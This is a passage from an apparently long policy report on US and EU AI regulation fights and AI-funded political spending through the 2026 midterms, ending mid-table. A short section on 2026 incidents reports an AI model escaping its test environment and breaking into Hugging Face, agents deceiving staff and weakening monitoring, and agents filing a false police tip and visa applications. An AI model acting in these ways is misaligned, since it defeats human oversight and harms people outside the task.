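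Small donors do not seem to have funded much of this advocacy. If Quinnipiac's sample is representative, about 100 million adults are very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. One dollar from each would have been more than Public First Action had raised by the end of June.

Anthropic's $40 million in gifts resemble what Olson called a privileged group, where one member will pay for a shared benefit alone. The company is worth close to $1 trillion, so the gifts are about one part in 25,000 of its value. They would pay for themselves if they raised that value by more than $40 million, perhaps by burdening a rival or improving Anthropic's reputation. They would also make sense if its leaders cared even slightly about preventing a catastrophe. The size of the gifts is therefore very weak evidence about the motive.

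A few patrons can solve the public's collective action problem, but they also choose which public good to pay for. A patron who fears human extinction will fund different work from one who fears unemployment, and the people who benefit have no say in the choice.

### Is the movement a front for leading developers?

David Sacks, an investor who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of pursuing regulatory capture by frightening people. He blamed the company for state rules that he said were hurting startups. Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz made a broader version of the argument in 2023, using Yandle's terms. In his account, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, and the bootleggers are AI executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors.

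Most leading developers have not supported safety rules, as they would be expected to if the rules mainly protected them. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025, Anthropic endorsed a milder Californian bill, SB 53, whose heaviest duties apply only to large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps fund, supported New York's RAISE Act only after the governor got it weakened.

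The bills also exempt most small firms from their main duties. Supporters add that a company able to spend $1 billion on training a model is unlikely to leave the market over a $1 million audit. The bills could still affect startups, because a growing startup may eventually cross the threshold and its investors care about future costs. But it is hard to see how a rule that applies only to the largest developers would protect them from smaller competitors.

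A narrower version of the charge, aimed at Anthropic alone, is more plausible. Anthropic already publishes safety plans and employs people to carry them out, so a law requiring every large developer to do the same would cost it less than it would cost a rival that had done nothing. The law would also help Anthropic if the company wants to be careful but fears losing customers to less careful companies. However, OpenAI and Google publish similar plans, so Anthropic would gain little against its two main competitors. It also hasn't had much success in capturing the federal government, which put export controls on its models.

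Some AI safety groups want rules that Anthropic is unlikely to welcome. ControlAI opposes superintelligence altogether, and the Center for AI Policy proposed licences for the most dangerous systems. Public Citizen, which wants strict rules on AI, takes no money from corporations. It makes little sense to call these groups fronts for a company whose business they would restrict so severely.

Anthropic's money could still affect which proposals get the most support. Even without being told to, a nonprofit that depends on the company may find it easier to campaign for published safety plans than for licences. Duke Energy had this kind of influence over the climate bill.

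### Is it a donor project?

Critics also say that donors have manufactured the demand for regulation. Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026) makes this case against Encode AI and the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that does not disclose its donors and whose leader and policy director both used to work at Open Philanthropy. In three Republican-controlled states, the groups hired lobbyists before Republican legislators introduced bills requiring AI companies to publish safety plans:

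- In Nebraska, they hired the same law firm within days of each other and spent nearly $50,000 between January and mid-March.
- In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a state representative, days before he introduced a bill that both groups supported. It also paid for a poll and used the results in mass text messages to voters.
- In Tennessee, they promoted another commissioned poll through a group called Tennesseans for AI Safety.

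The groups replied that they are nonpartisan and work with legislators from both parties. The Secure AI Project added that the public overwhelmingly supports guardrails, and that this probably explains why so many elected officials ask it for help.

The evidence shows organised lobbying by groups with national donors, which the name Tennesseans for AI Safety could easily obscure. It doesn't show that the money bought the bills. Lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them, and Fiefia may have received the donation because he was planning a bill. Polls that an advocacy group pays for deserve some suspicion, since the group can choose questions that favour its position, but independent national polls show similar results.

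The industry side depends on large donors at least as much. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. Both sides rely on a few patrons, so that is no reason to believe one over the other. The pro-safeguard side's better claim to speak for the public is that most people agree with it about the rules.

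That claim has limits, because 74 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Many people who want safety standards would probably be uneasy to learn that an AI company is the largest known donor to a group campaigning for those standards.

### Safety, ethics and populism

The groups that want more regulation don't form one movement. Gage distinguishes several factions on this side:

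| Faction | What it sees as the problem | Political money |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Advanced AI could be catastrophic | Anthropic, its staff and other large donors |
| AI ethics | Harms that AI already does, such as discrimination | None spent on elections |
| AI populists | Who controls AI, more than the technology itself | AI workers, unions and Democratic donors |
| MAGA populists | Big Tech and data centers | No election group of their own |

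The descriptions of the problem for AI ethics and MAGA populists simplify a wider range of views.

The populists' strategy conflicts with the safety groups' funding. Guardrails Alliance says it wants to make AI money "politically toxic", while Public First Action relies heavily on money from Anthropic. If voters rejected every candidate backed by an AI company, they would reject some of Anthropic's allies too.

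The groups also disagree about political parties. Public First Action supports both Democrats and Republicans, and in July it announced a $15 million project to win over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). Tomorrow Together, another populist group, wants Democrats to become the party that stands up to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance has opposed some Democrats as well, and Curi reports that other Democrats warned this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate.

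Public opinion gives both strategies some support. Neither party has secured the public's trust on AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle it well, and in a July survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 51 percent agreed with neither on AI policy. But opinion is becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives had that concern in 2023. By 2026, the share had risen to 61 percent among liberals but had barely changed among conservatives, at 44 percent.

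A party that adopts the cause can give it energy and voters, but a federal law will probably need 60 votes in the Senate. The bipartisan strategy therefore seems better suited to passing one, provided Republican politicians respond to it. The populist strategy may do more to make voters care about the issue, which is still a low priority for them compared with the cost of living.

### Researchers or advocates?

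People who work on AI policy also disagree about whom to hire. By one 2025 estimate, the field in the United States had about three researchers for every advocate, and some advocates wanted to reverse that ratio. They argue that researchers already understand the main problem: a company that releases a dangerous system early keeps the profits, while other people bear most of the risk. In their view, another paper won't change that incentive but a law could, and even a law that went out of date in a few years would protect people in the meantime.

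The three main arguments for waiting are that nobody is sure which policies would reliably help, that the field hasn't learned to campaign well, and that it lacks senior politicians. The last seems outdated now that former members of Congress lobby for safety groups and run Public First Action. The first is stronger. For example, a bill might identify dangerous models by the computing power used to train them, and then miss some if training methods changed. But a regulator could update such a threshold, and companies would not stop releasing models while researchers looked for a better one.

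In the fight over the Volcker rule, detailed comments had more influence than form letters, which suggests that research and advocacy are hard to separate. A campaign needs people who can draft a definition as well as people who can get a meeting with officials. Hiring more advocates would help most if they had good research to present.

Tax law probably also pushes the field towards research, because it limits how much charities may spend on lobbying but not on studying policy. Donors' preferences matter too, as the Center for AI Policy found when its usual donors stopped paying for its advocacy.

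## Who has won the legislative fights over AI so far?

Each side has mostly stopped the other from getting what it wanted from Congress. By December 2026, Congress had passed no AI safety law and had declined to override state laws. The pro-safeguard side has won state laws on the largest AI developers in California, New York and Illinois, though the California and New York laws require much less of companies than earlier versions did.

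### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main AI safety bills. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, on September 29, 2024, and signed the second, SB 53, exactly a year later. Both cover frontier models, the most powerful AI systems, identified as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The comparison below relies mainly on the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators about to vote on that bill.

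| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models that cost over $100 million to train | All frontier developers; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Before training | Safety protocol, cybersecurity, ability to shut the model down | No separate duty |
| Before release | Assess the risks; no release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a report on the model; no ban on release |
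| Safety plan | Must include safeguards named in the law | Developer writes, publishes and follows its own |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Oversight | New state board that could change which models the law covers | Existing agencies; one may recommend changes |
| Data centers | Must check whether customers plan to train a covered model | No duty |
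| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have required companies to take specific steps to prevent a disaster, while SB 53 mostly makes them publish what they already do. A large developer has to follow its own plan, but the law sets no standard for how good the plan must be. SB 1047 would also have allowed much larger fines. If a model trained with $1 billion of computing power had caused deaths, the fine for a first offence could have been $100 million.

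Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did several Californian Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. In his veto message, Newsom said that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large models the bill covered, and that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when they did basic tasks. Michigan Public (2024) reports that he also worried about burdening California's leading AI companies during a global race.

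Newsom's point about smaller models can't have been decisive, because he later signed SB 53, which concentrates on the biggest developers at least as much. The main change was a lighter burden on companies, so the industry's objections probably mattered. But Newsom also said he wanted rules based on evidence, and SB 53 follows many recommendations from an expert group he appointed after the veto.

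SB 53 also provides the clearest evidence that lobbying has changed the text of an AI law. The committee's analysis lists 13 ways legislators narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Legislators dropped yearly outside audits that would have begun in 2030. They cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million, took whistleblower protection away from contractors, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that had hurt someone. They also barred cities and counties from regulating frontier models, so campaigners can't seek local rules on them as tobacco campaigners did.

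More than 50 organisations, including Anthropic, labour unions and child-safety groups, had registered support for the bill. Only nine, all business associations, opposed it or wanted further changes. These nine had disproportionate influence, probably because Newsom had already vetoed one bill and Wiener could not risk losing a second. The Assembly passed the narrowed bill by 45 votes to 7, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025).

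### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It required them to report safety incidents within 72 hours and set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

New York's governor can ask for amendments after a bill has passed (MultiState, 2025), and Kathy Hochul did so before signing the bill in December 2025. The amended law largely follows SB 53. It drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the largest fines to $1 million and $3 million, but it keeps the 72-hour deadline. It also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to oversee developers, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027.

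The industry had lobbied Hochul for changes like these, but there was also a reasonable argument for them. Complying with nearly identical rules in two states costs companies less than complying with different ones, and a developer that already complies with SB 53 has little more to do in New York.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). California legislators had cut that requirement from SB 53 only ten months earlier, so a campaign that loses a provision in one state can evidently win it in another. But the Illinois audits don't start until 2028, which gives opponents time to seek a repeal or a federal override.

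### Colorado's retreat

Colorado passed a broad AI law in May 2024, before any of these, but it addressed discrimination rather than catastrophic risk. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that helped decide who got a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Governor Jared Polis signed it with open misgivings and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

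Colorado legislators could not agree on how to revise the state's 2024 AI Act. In August 2025 they postponed it to the end of June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people when an automated system has affected a decision about them, and it drops the general duty of care.

Technology companies lobbied against Colorado's original law, but it also covered thousands of employers, lenders, landlords and hospitals that only used AI. Unlike frontier developers, these organisations existed in every legislator's district, which may help explain why California's law took effect on schedule and Colorado's did not.

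### The case against the bills

Some objections to these laws have merit, regardless of who funds them. In a joint letter on SB 53, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that a law should cover models based on their risk, not the size of the company that made them. They pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a powerful model with a small staff. Newsom's expert group had warned against thresholds based on company size for the same reason.

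The association's argument that the bill covers too few companies would have been more convincing if legislators hadn't just raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to satisfy the bill's opponents. The association had also asked for a lighter bill, so it may not want either version.

The associations also objected that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error, and they asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. They worried that spies or criminals might steal the risk assessments that companies must send to the state. That danger is real, since a summary of what an unreleased model can do would help an attacker. SB 53 keeps the assessments confidential and requires the state to limit access to them, but these protections can't rule out theft.

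Disclosure laws may also achieve little. In its letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said the bill would formalise what it and many other frontier developers already did. If so, the law changes nothing about how those developers behave today. Anthropic argued that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety work. This is plausible, and it means the law's value depends mostly on what companies would have done without it, which nobody can observe.

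Finally, legislators may be acting too early. Rules written before anyone understands the risks could miss the real dangers, while waiting for proof could leave too little time to respond. The California committee's analysis calls this an "evidence dilemma". The risk of acting too early is a better argument against detailed technical requirements, like some of those in SB 1047, than against requiring incident reports, which would supply some of the missing evidence.

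### Three attempts to override the states

The industry's main argument for federal preemption is that 50 different sets of rules would slow AI development and burden small companies the most. In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a large tax and budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. The moratorium included no federal safety rules to replace the state ones.

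Technology companies and their trade associations lobbied for the moratorium on state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors opposed it, along with 40 attorneys general from both parties, hundreds of state legislators, unions, child-safety groups and conservative populists such as Steve Bannon. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Senator Ted Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

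That vote exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had supported the moratorium, including Cruz, voted to remove it once it was sure to lose. Republicans held 53 seats, so four of them were enough to defeat the moratorium if every Democrat voted against it.

Federalism probably explains the result better than safety groups' lobbying does. Governors and attorneys general who would lose power have a concentrated interest in keeping it, along with staff and easy access to senators. The moratorium was also so broad that it united people who cared about different state laws, on subjects from child safety to music.

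Republicans tried again that autumn, aiming to attach preemption to the annual defence bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). President Trump publicly supported a single federal standard, but congressional leaders left the clause out in December because too many members of both parties objected.

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that told the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, and threatened some states' broadband funding. It singled out Colorado's law. But a president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so they stayed in force unless a court blocked them.

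The third attempt offered federal safety duties in return for preemption. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page House draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years but left states free to regulate how people use them. Similar federal duties would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Fines could have reached $1 million per day, so a month-long violation could have cost $30 million, far more than under SB 53.

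The draft might therefore have tightened the existing rules for frontier developers while stopping states from going further. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor on state laws into "a federal ceiling". His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan not to support preemption. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' AI commission opposed the draft within hours.

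The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* questioned whether anyone could draw a clear line between developing AI and deploying it. That line would have decided which state laws survived. A rule against chatbots that encourage self-harm, for example, might seem to regulate deployment, but a company may have to train its model differently to comply.

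In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a slimmer bill, the FRONTIER Act, which limited preemption to three functions, as *Congress moves at tech pace* explains. The bill also addressed the objection about company size by counting a developer as large if it had at least $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years. This made it harder for a company that spends heavily but sells little to avoid the main duties.

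Anthropic is the largest known donor to pro-safeguard groups, but its own proposal shows that the two want different things. In October, the company circulated a draft federal bill that would have preempted SB 53, the law it had endorsed a year earlier. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. Safety advocates, including Encode AI's general counsel, attacked the draft, and Anthropic said it would change the preemption language and reconsider the threshold.

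Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 had already said that federal rules would be better than a patchwork of state ones, so its later position was not a complete reversal.

### What the 2026 incidents changed

The first big shock of 2026 came when Anthropic disclosed that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat willing to support preempting state AI laws, and the Institute for Law & AI reports that Trahan cited the Mythos announcement as her reason for joining him. Fear of AI therefore helped the case for preemption at first, because it made a federal safety law seem urgent enough to justify giving up state powers.

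Later events made the danger less hypothetical. During 2026, an OpenAI model escaped from its isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline were a response to the models' hacking abilities. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, a press release from Representative Ted Lieu's office, cites both incidents in support of a bill to require a "kill switch". It fairly calls the use of an export law awkward, which is a reason to give the government a power designed for the purpose.

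In October, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken the company's monitoring systems while coding. Anthropic said that its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide and tried to apply for visas on a government website.

These incidents fit the looser definition of a focusing event better than the strict one. The companies knew about them before the public did, and the harm was small compared with a car crash or a financial crisis. But the incidents pointed to worse harm to come and gave campaigners something more concrete than forecasts. AI workers also added to the pressure. According to the office of Rep. George Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a July statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace AI development.

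Congress responded to the incidents with many bills but no laws. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a kill-switch bill, Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that senators expected none of these to advance. Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. The incidents put AI safety firmly on the agenda, but that is only the first of the three stages of success.

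### Three federal bills and a reluctant White House

By December 4, 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
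|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy |
| Who checks the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main requirement | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Government approval before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
| Republican sponsors | None | None | One |

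The SAFE AI Act is the strictest bill. It would make developers liable when their models harm other people through unintended actions, and it would let the government require limits on how fast a company's models gain new abilities. In effect, regulators could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research. But most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long time when developers release new models every few weeks.

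None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. In 18 months, the leading proposals had gone from overriding nearly all state AI laws for ten years, to overriding laws on development for three years, to overriding laws on three specific functions, to overriding no stronger laws. The incidents and party politics are both likely reasons. Obernolte is not a sponsor of the revised FRONTIER Act, so Trahan no longer had to include what he wanted, and Democrats were about to take control of Congress.

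The White House still prefers measures that don't require new laws. In June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the administration as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. In October, federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents, and Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" to assess the risks. The force later gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

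This approach is only partly voluntary, because a company that has seen the government take a competitor's models offline has a strong reason to accept a review it could legally refuse. Hashim argues that the MONITOR Act's licences would formalise what the administration already does. But a law would set out when the government may block a model, and it would still apply under the next president. Any of the three bills would need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and probably 60 votes in the Senate.

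### How Europe compares

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024, before any American state had a frontier safety law. It bans a few uses of AI, sets duties for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and lending, and regulates general-purpose models like the ones behind ChatGPT.

AI developers gained a lot while the EU was drafting its AI Act. Documents that TIME published in 2023 show OpenAI had told EU officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk, and the final Act does not automatically classify them as high-risk. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy proposed letting developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany had promising AI companies to protect, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, and Mistral had lobbied hard.

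The EU's AI Act was a compromise. It requires documentation and copyright policies from most developers of general-purpose models. It requires risk assessments, incident reports and security measures only for the most powerful models, by default those trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the EU's rules cover more models.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act, which applies to them whether or not they sign the code. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety.

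The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in revenue, the limit would be €600 million, far more than any American state law on frontier AI allows.

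The high-risk rules did worse. Dozens of European companies asked for a two-year pause, and in 2026 the EU postponed most of these rules from that August to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2028. Lobbying doesn't fully explain the delay, because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. But as in Colorado, rules that affected many ordinary businesses were delayed, while the rules for a few frontier developers took effect.

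### The record so far

The table sorts the main fights by result. The last column gives a judgement about what caused each result, and these judgements have stronger evidence in some rows than in others.

| Result | Measure | What probably mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Illinois SB 315, 2026 | State politics and earlier laws to copy; the evidence on lobbying is thin |
| Passed but weakened | California SB 53, 2025 | Lobbying, backed by the risk of a second veto |
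| Passed but weakened | New York RAISE Act, 2025 | Lobbying, and the case for matching California |
| Passed but weakened | EU AI Act, 2024 | National governments protecting their own firms; later, late technical standards |
| Passed, then delayed and replaced | Colorado AI Act, 2024 | Lobbying by many kinds of business, and real difficulty in applying the law |
| Blocked | California SB 1047, 2024 | Lobbying and objections on the merits, which are hard to separate |
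| Blocked | Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Federalism, and a split among Republicans |
| Blocked | Preemption in the defence bill, 2025 | The same |
| Dropped | Great American AI Act draft, 2026 | Party politics and opposition to preemption |
| Not passed | FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, 2026 | Too early to say; little Republican support |

Both sides have found it easier to defend existing law than to change it, which matches what Baumgartner and colleagues saw on the issues they followed. The light-regulation side had far more lobbyists in Washington and the president's support for preemption, but still lost twice. Its spending seems to have had more effect in California and New York, where a bill was likely to pass in some form and only its contents were undecided.

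## What did AI money achieve in the 2026 US elections?

AI money had less visible effect on the 2026 elections than on the wording of state laws. The candidate whom the side favoring light regulation most wanted to stop lost, but the winner also campaigned on AI safety. In November, most of the Republicans whom either side backed in close races lost. It is harder to tell whether the money made other politicians more cautious about regulating AI, which was one of its main purposes.

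### The Fairshake model

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as raising a very large fund, spending heavily against candidates who want stricter rules, and giving money to actual or potential allies in both parties.

Fairshake's best-known target in 2024 was Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. When Brown lost, Fairshake took credit, and the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase said that being "anti-crypto" was a good way to end a career. The message was mainly for other politicians. As a hypothetical example, if a fund spends $10 million to beat one critic and 50 other legislators then decide to avoid the subject, it has spent $200,000 per legislator and can use the rest of its money to threaten them again.

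This can work even if voters don't care about the industry. In 2024, the crypto groups' ads in battleground races avoided mentioning crypto (Fortune, 2024). An ad can attack a candidate over anything voters dislike, as long as other politicians know who paid for it and why.

Fairshake also gives smaller sums to many candidates who are almost certain to win, which rewards its allies and improves its record. In 2026 it claimed to have backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. Molly White, an independent researcher and critic of the tech industry, found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Its biggest loss was to Brown, who returned to the Senate although the crypto industry had spent $64 million to keep him out.

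### The rival networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and the investor Ron Conway. It promised to oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China overtake the United States in AI, and politicians who supported those policies. It spends through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. It later added Building the Future, a super PAC that supports data centers.

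Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future, with Anthropic among its funders. It has the same structure, with one group for Democrats (Jobs and Democracy) and one for Republicans (Defending Our Values). Two newer pro-safeguard groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, tried to make AI itself a campaign issue. By contrast, the television and digital ads of Public First and Leading the Future largely avoided the subject, according to *Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026).

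### Money raised, spent and held

News reports often confused how much the networks had raised, had spent and still held. The table uses figures from Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* and Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, plus Public First Action's own fundraising total.

| $ million | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised by June 2026 | More than 75 | More than 80, through its nonprofit |
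| Spent on congressional races by mid-June | 23.5 | 16.6 |
| Held by super PACs on June 30 | 31.5, not counting affiliates | 2.1 |

The last row shows Public First with almost no money because it leaves out the group's nonprofit, where Public First kept most of its funds. The nonprofit doesn't have to publish its balance, and it passed nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter alone. Axios concluded from the super PAC filings, which don't include that balance, that safety groups were far behind the industry in fundraising.

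The $100 million figure Leading the Future gave at launch probably included pledges, since it had reported raising only a little over $75 million by June. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that it spent roughly $30 million on congressional races and ended the campaign with just over $20 million. That leaves at least $20 million for other purposes. Some of it went to a group supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and the rest presumably paid for staff, consultants and other advertising. An analysis by The Intercept put the network's balance in late October at $34 million, and spending on races in the last week can't explain the difference between the two balances.

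Published totals for election spending also differ. Tech Influence Watch, White's tracker, lists $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker run by Transformer, a news site on AI policy, lists $72.3 million, with $27.9 million on the light-regulation side and $44.4 million on the pro-safeguard side. Different cut-off dates may explain part of the gap, as may spending by groups outside the main networks, such as Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group that spent about $2 million on Senate races in four states.

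Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, counted more than $29 million from AI boosters, close to Transformer's figure, but only $21 million from AI sceptics. The sceptic total seems to leave out most of the money spent for Alex Bores in New York. Bores received about $15 million, but he is not one of the only two candidates Rouhandeh names as having received more than $1 million in support from sceptics.

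According to Transformer's figures, the pro-safeguard side outspent its opponents by about 1.6 to 1, whereas in lobbying its opponents spend more. These totals leave out state races, though, and Meta was funding super PACs in Texas and California to influence state AI policy.

AI super PACs accounted for well under 1 percent of spending on the midterms. Candidates, parties and outside groups spent nearly $12 billion in total, according to International Business Times' *The Midterms Are Set To Cost Nearly $12 Billion* (2026). Elon Musk alone gave more than $400 million.

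### New York's 12th District

Almost a third of the money on each side went to one Democratic primary, for the Manhattan seat in Congress that Jerry Nadler was retiring from. The district votes so heavily Democratic that the primary usually decides who wins the seat. Bores, a state assemblyman who had once worked for Palantir and had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, entered the race in October 2025.

Leading the Future attacked Bores soon after he entered the race. In an early advertisement, it warned that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules. By the primary on June 23, Leading the Future had spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). You Can Push Back, a super PAC started by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, spent nearly $2 million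 more supporting Bores. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in total, which made the race the most expensive House primary of the year.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and later called for "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Leading the Future's advertising may have kept one critic out of Congress, but it did not get the group a representative who wanted light regulation. Public First lost the race it spent the most on, despite outspending its rival nearly two to one.

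The attacks may not have hurt Bores. Just before the vote, Michigan Public reported that the advertising, mailings and texts seemed mainly to have made him better known in a crowded field. Other groups also spent at least $15 million on the race, and voters had reasons unrelated to AI for choosing Lasher.

White told Michigan Public that one junior member of Congress was unlikely to have much effect on AI regulation, and that both networks mostly wanted to send a message to other candidates. The message from New York was mixed, because a legislator thinking of sponsoring a safety bill could see that Leading the Future might spend $8 million against them, but also that Public First might spend $15 million to help. The threat of opposition spending should deter legislators less when a rival fund may support them. Fairshake's targets in 2024 had no anti-crypto fund of comparable size behind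 them.

### Donors and staff turn against Leading the Future

Leading the Future received no new donations in the third quarter of 2026. Around the end of September, news broke that Brockman had withdrawn a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected. This was apparently a second donation, since campaign finance filings still show $25 million from him and his wife. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) says that reporting by Transformer, the publication it appeared in, contributed to the objections. It also reports that an aide to Conway said he regretted donating to the group.

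OpenAI's staff had a kind of influence that ordinary voters lack. An AI company depends on a fairly small number of skilled employees who could easily move to a competitor, so its leaders have good reason not to anger them. The $25 million was also about a third of what the group had raised by June. A lobby with a few very rich donors can start quickly, as Olson's theory predicts, but it can also lose much of its budget when one of them changes his mind.

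In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. By then, some of Leading the Future's spending had little to do with its original aims. It spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the bill to require a "kill switch" for AI systems.

### The general election

Sledge found that by late October the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but only 5 percent of their direct election spending had gone to contested general election races. In the end, Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

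The competitive race it spent the most on was in South Carolina. Darline Graham, a Republican, took the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July. In an August debate she said, "We need to build data centers." American Mission and Building the Future spent $4.8 million supporting her, by Sataua's count, including money for her primary runoff. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and built a website with that name. A Democratic group said in an advertisement that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign" to escape regulation. A poll in the final week showed the candidates tied, and Andrews won by 51.1 to 46.7 percent in a state that usually elects Republicans easily.

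The table lists this contest and eight others, using figures from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some of the money went to the same candidates' primaries.

| Race | AI money | Result for the spender |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
| Montana 1st | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
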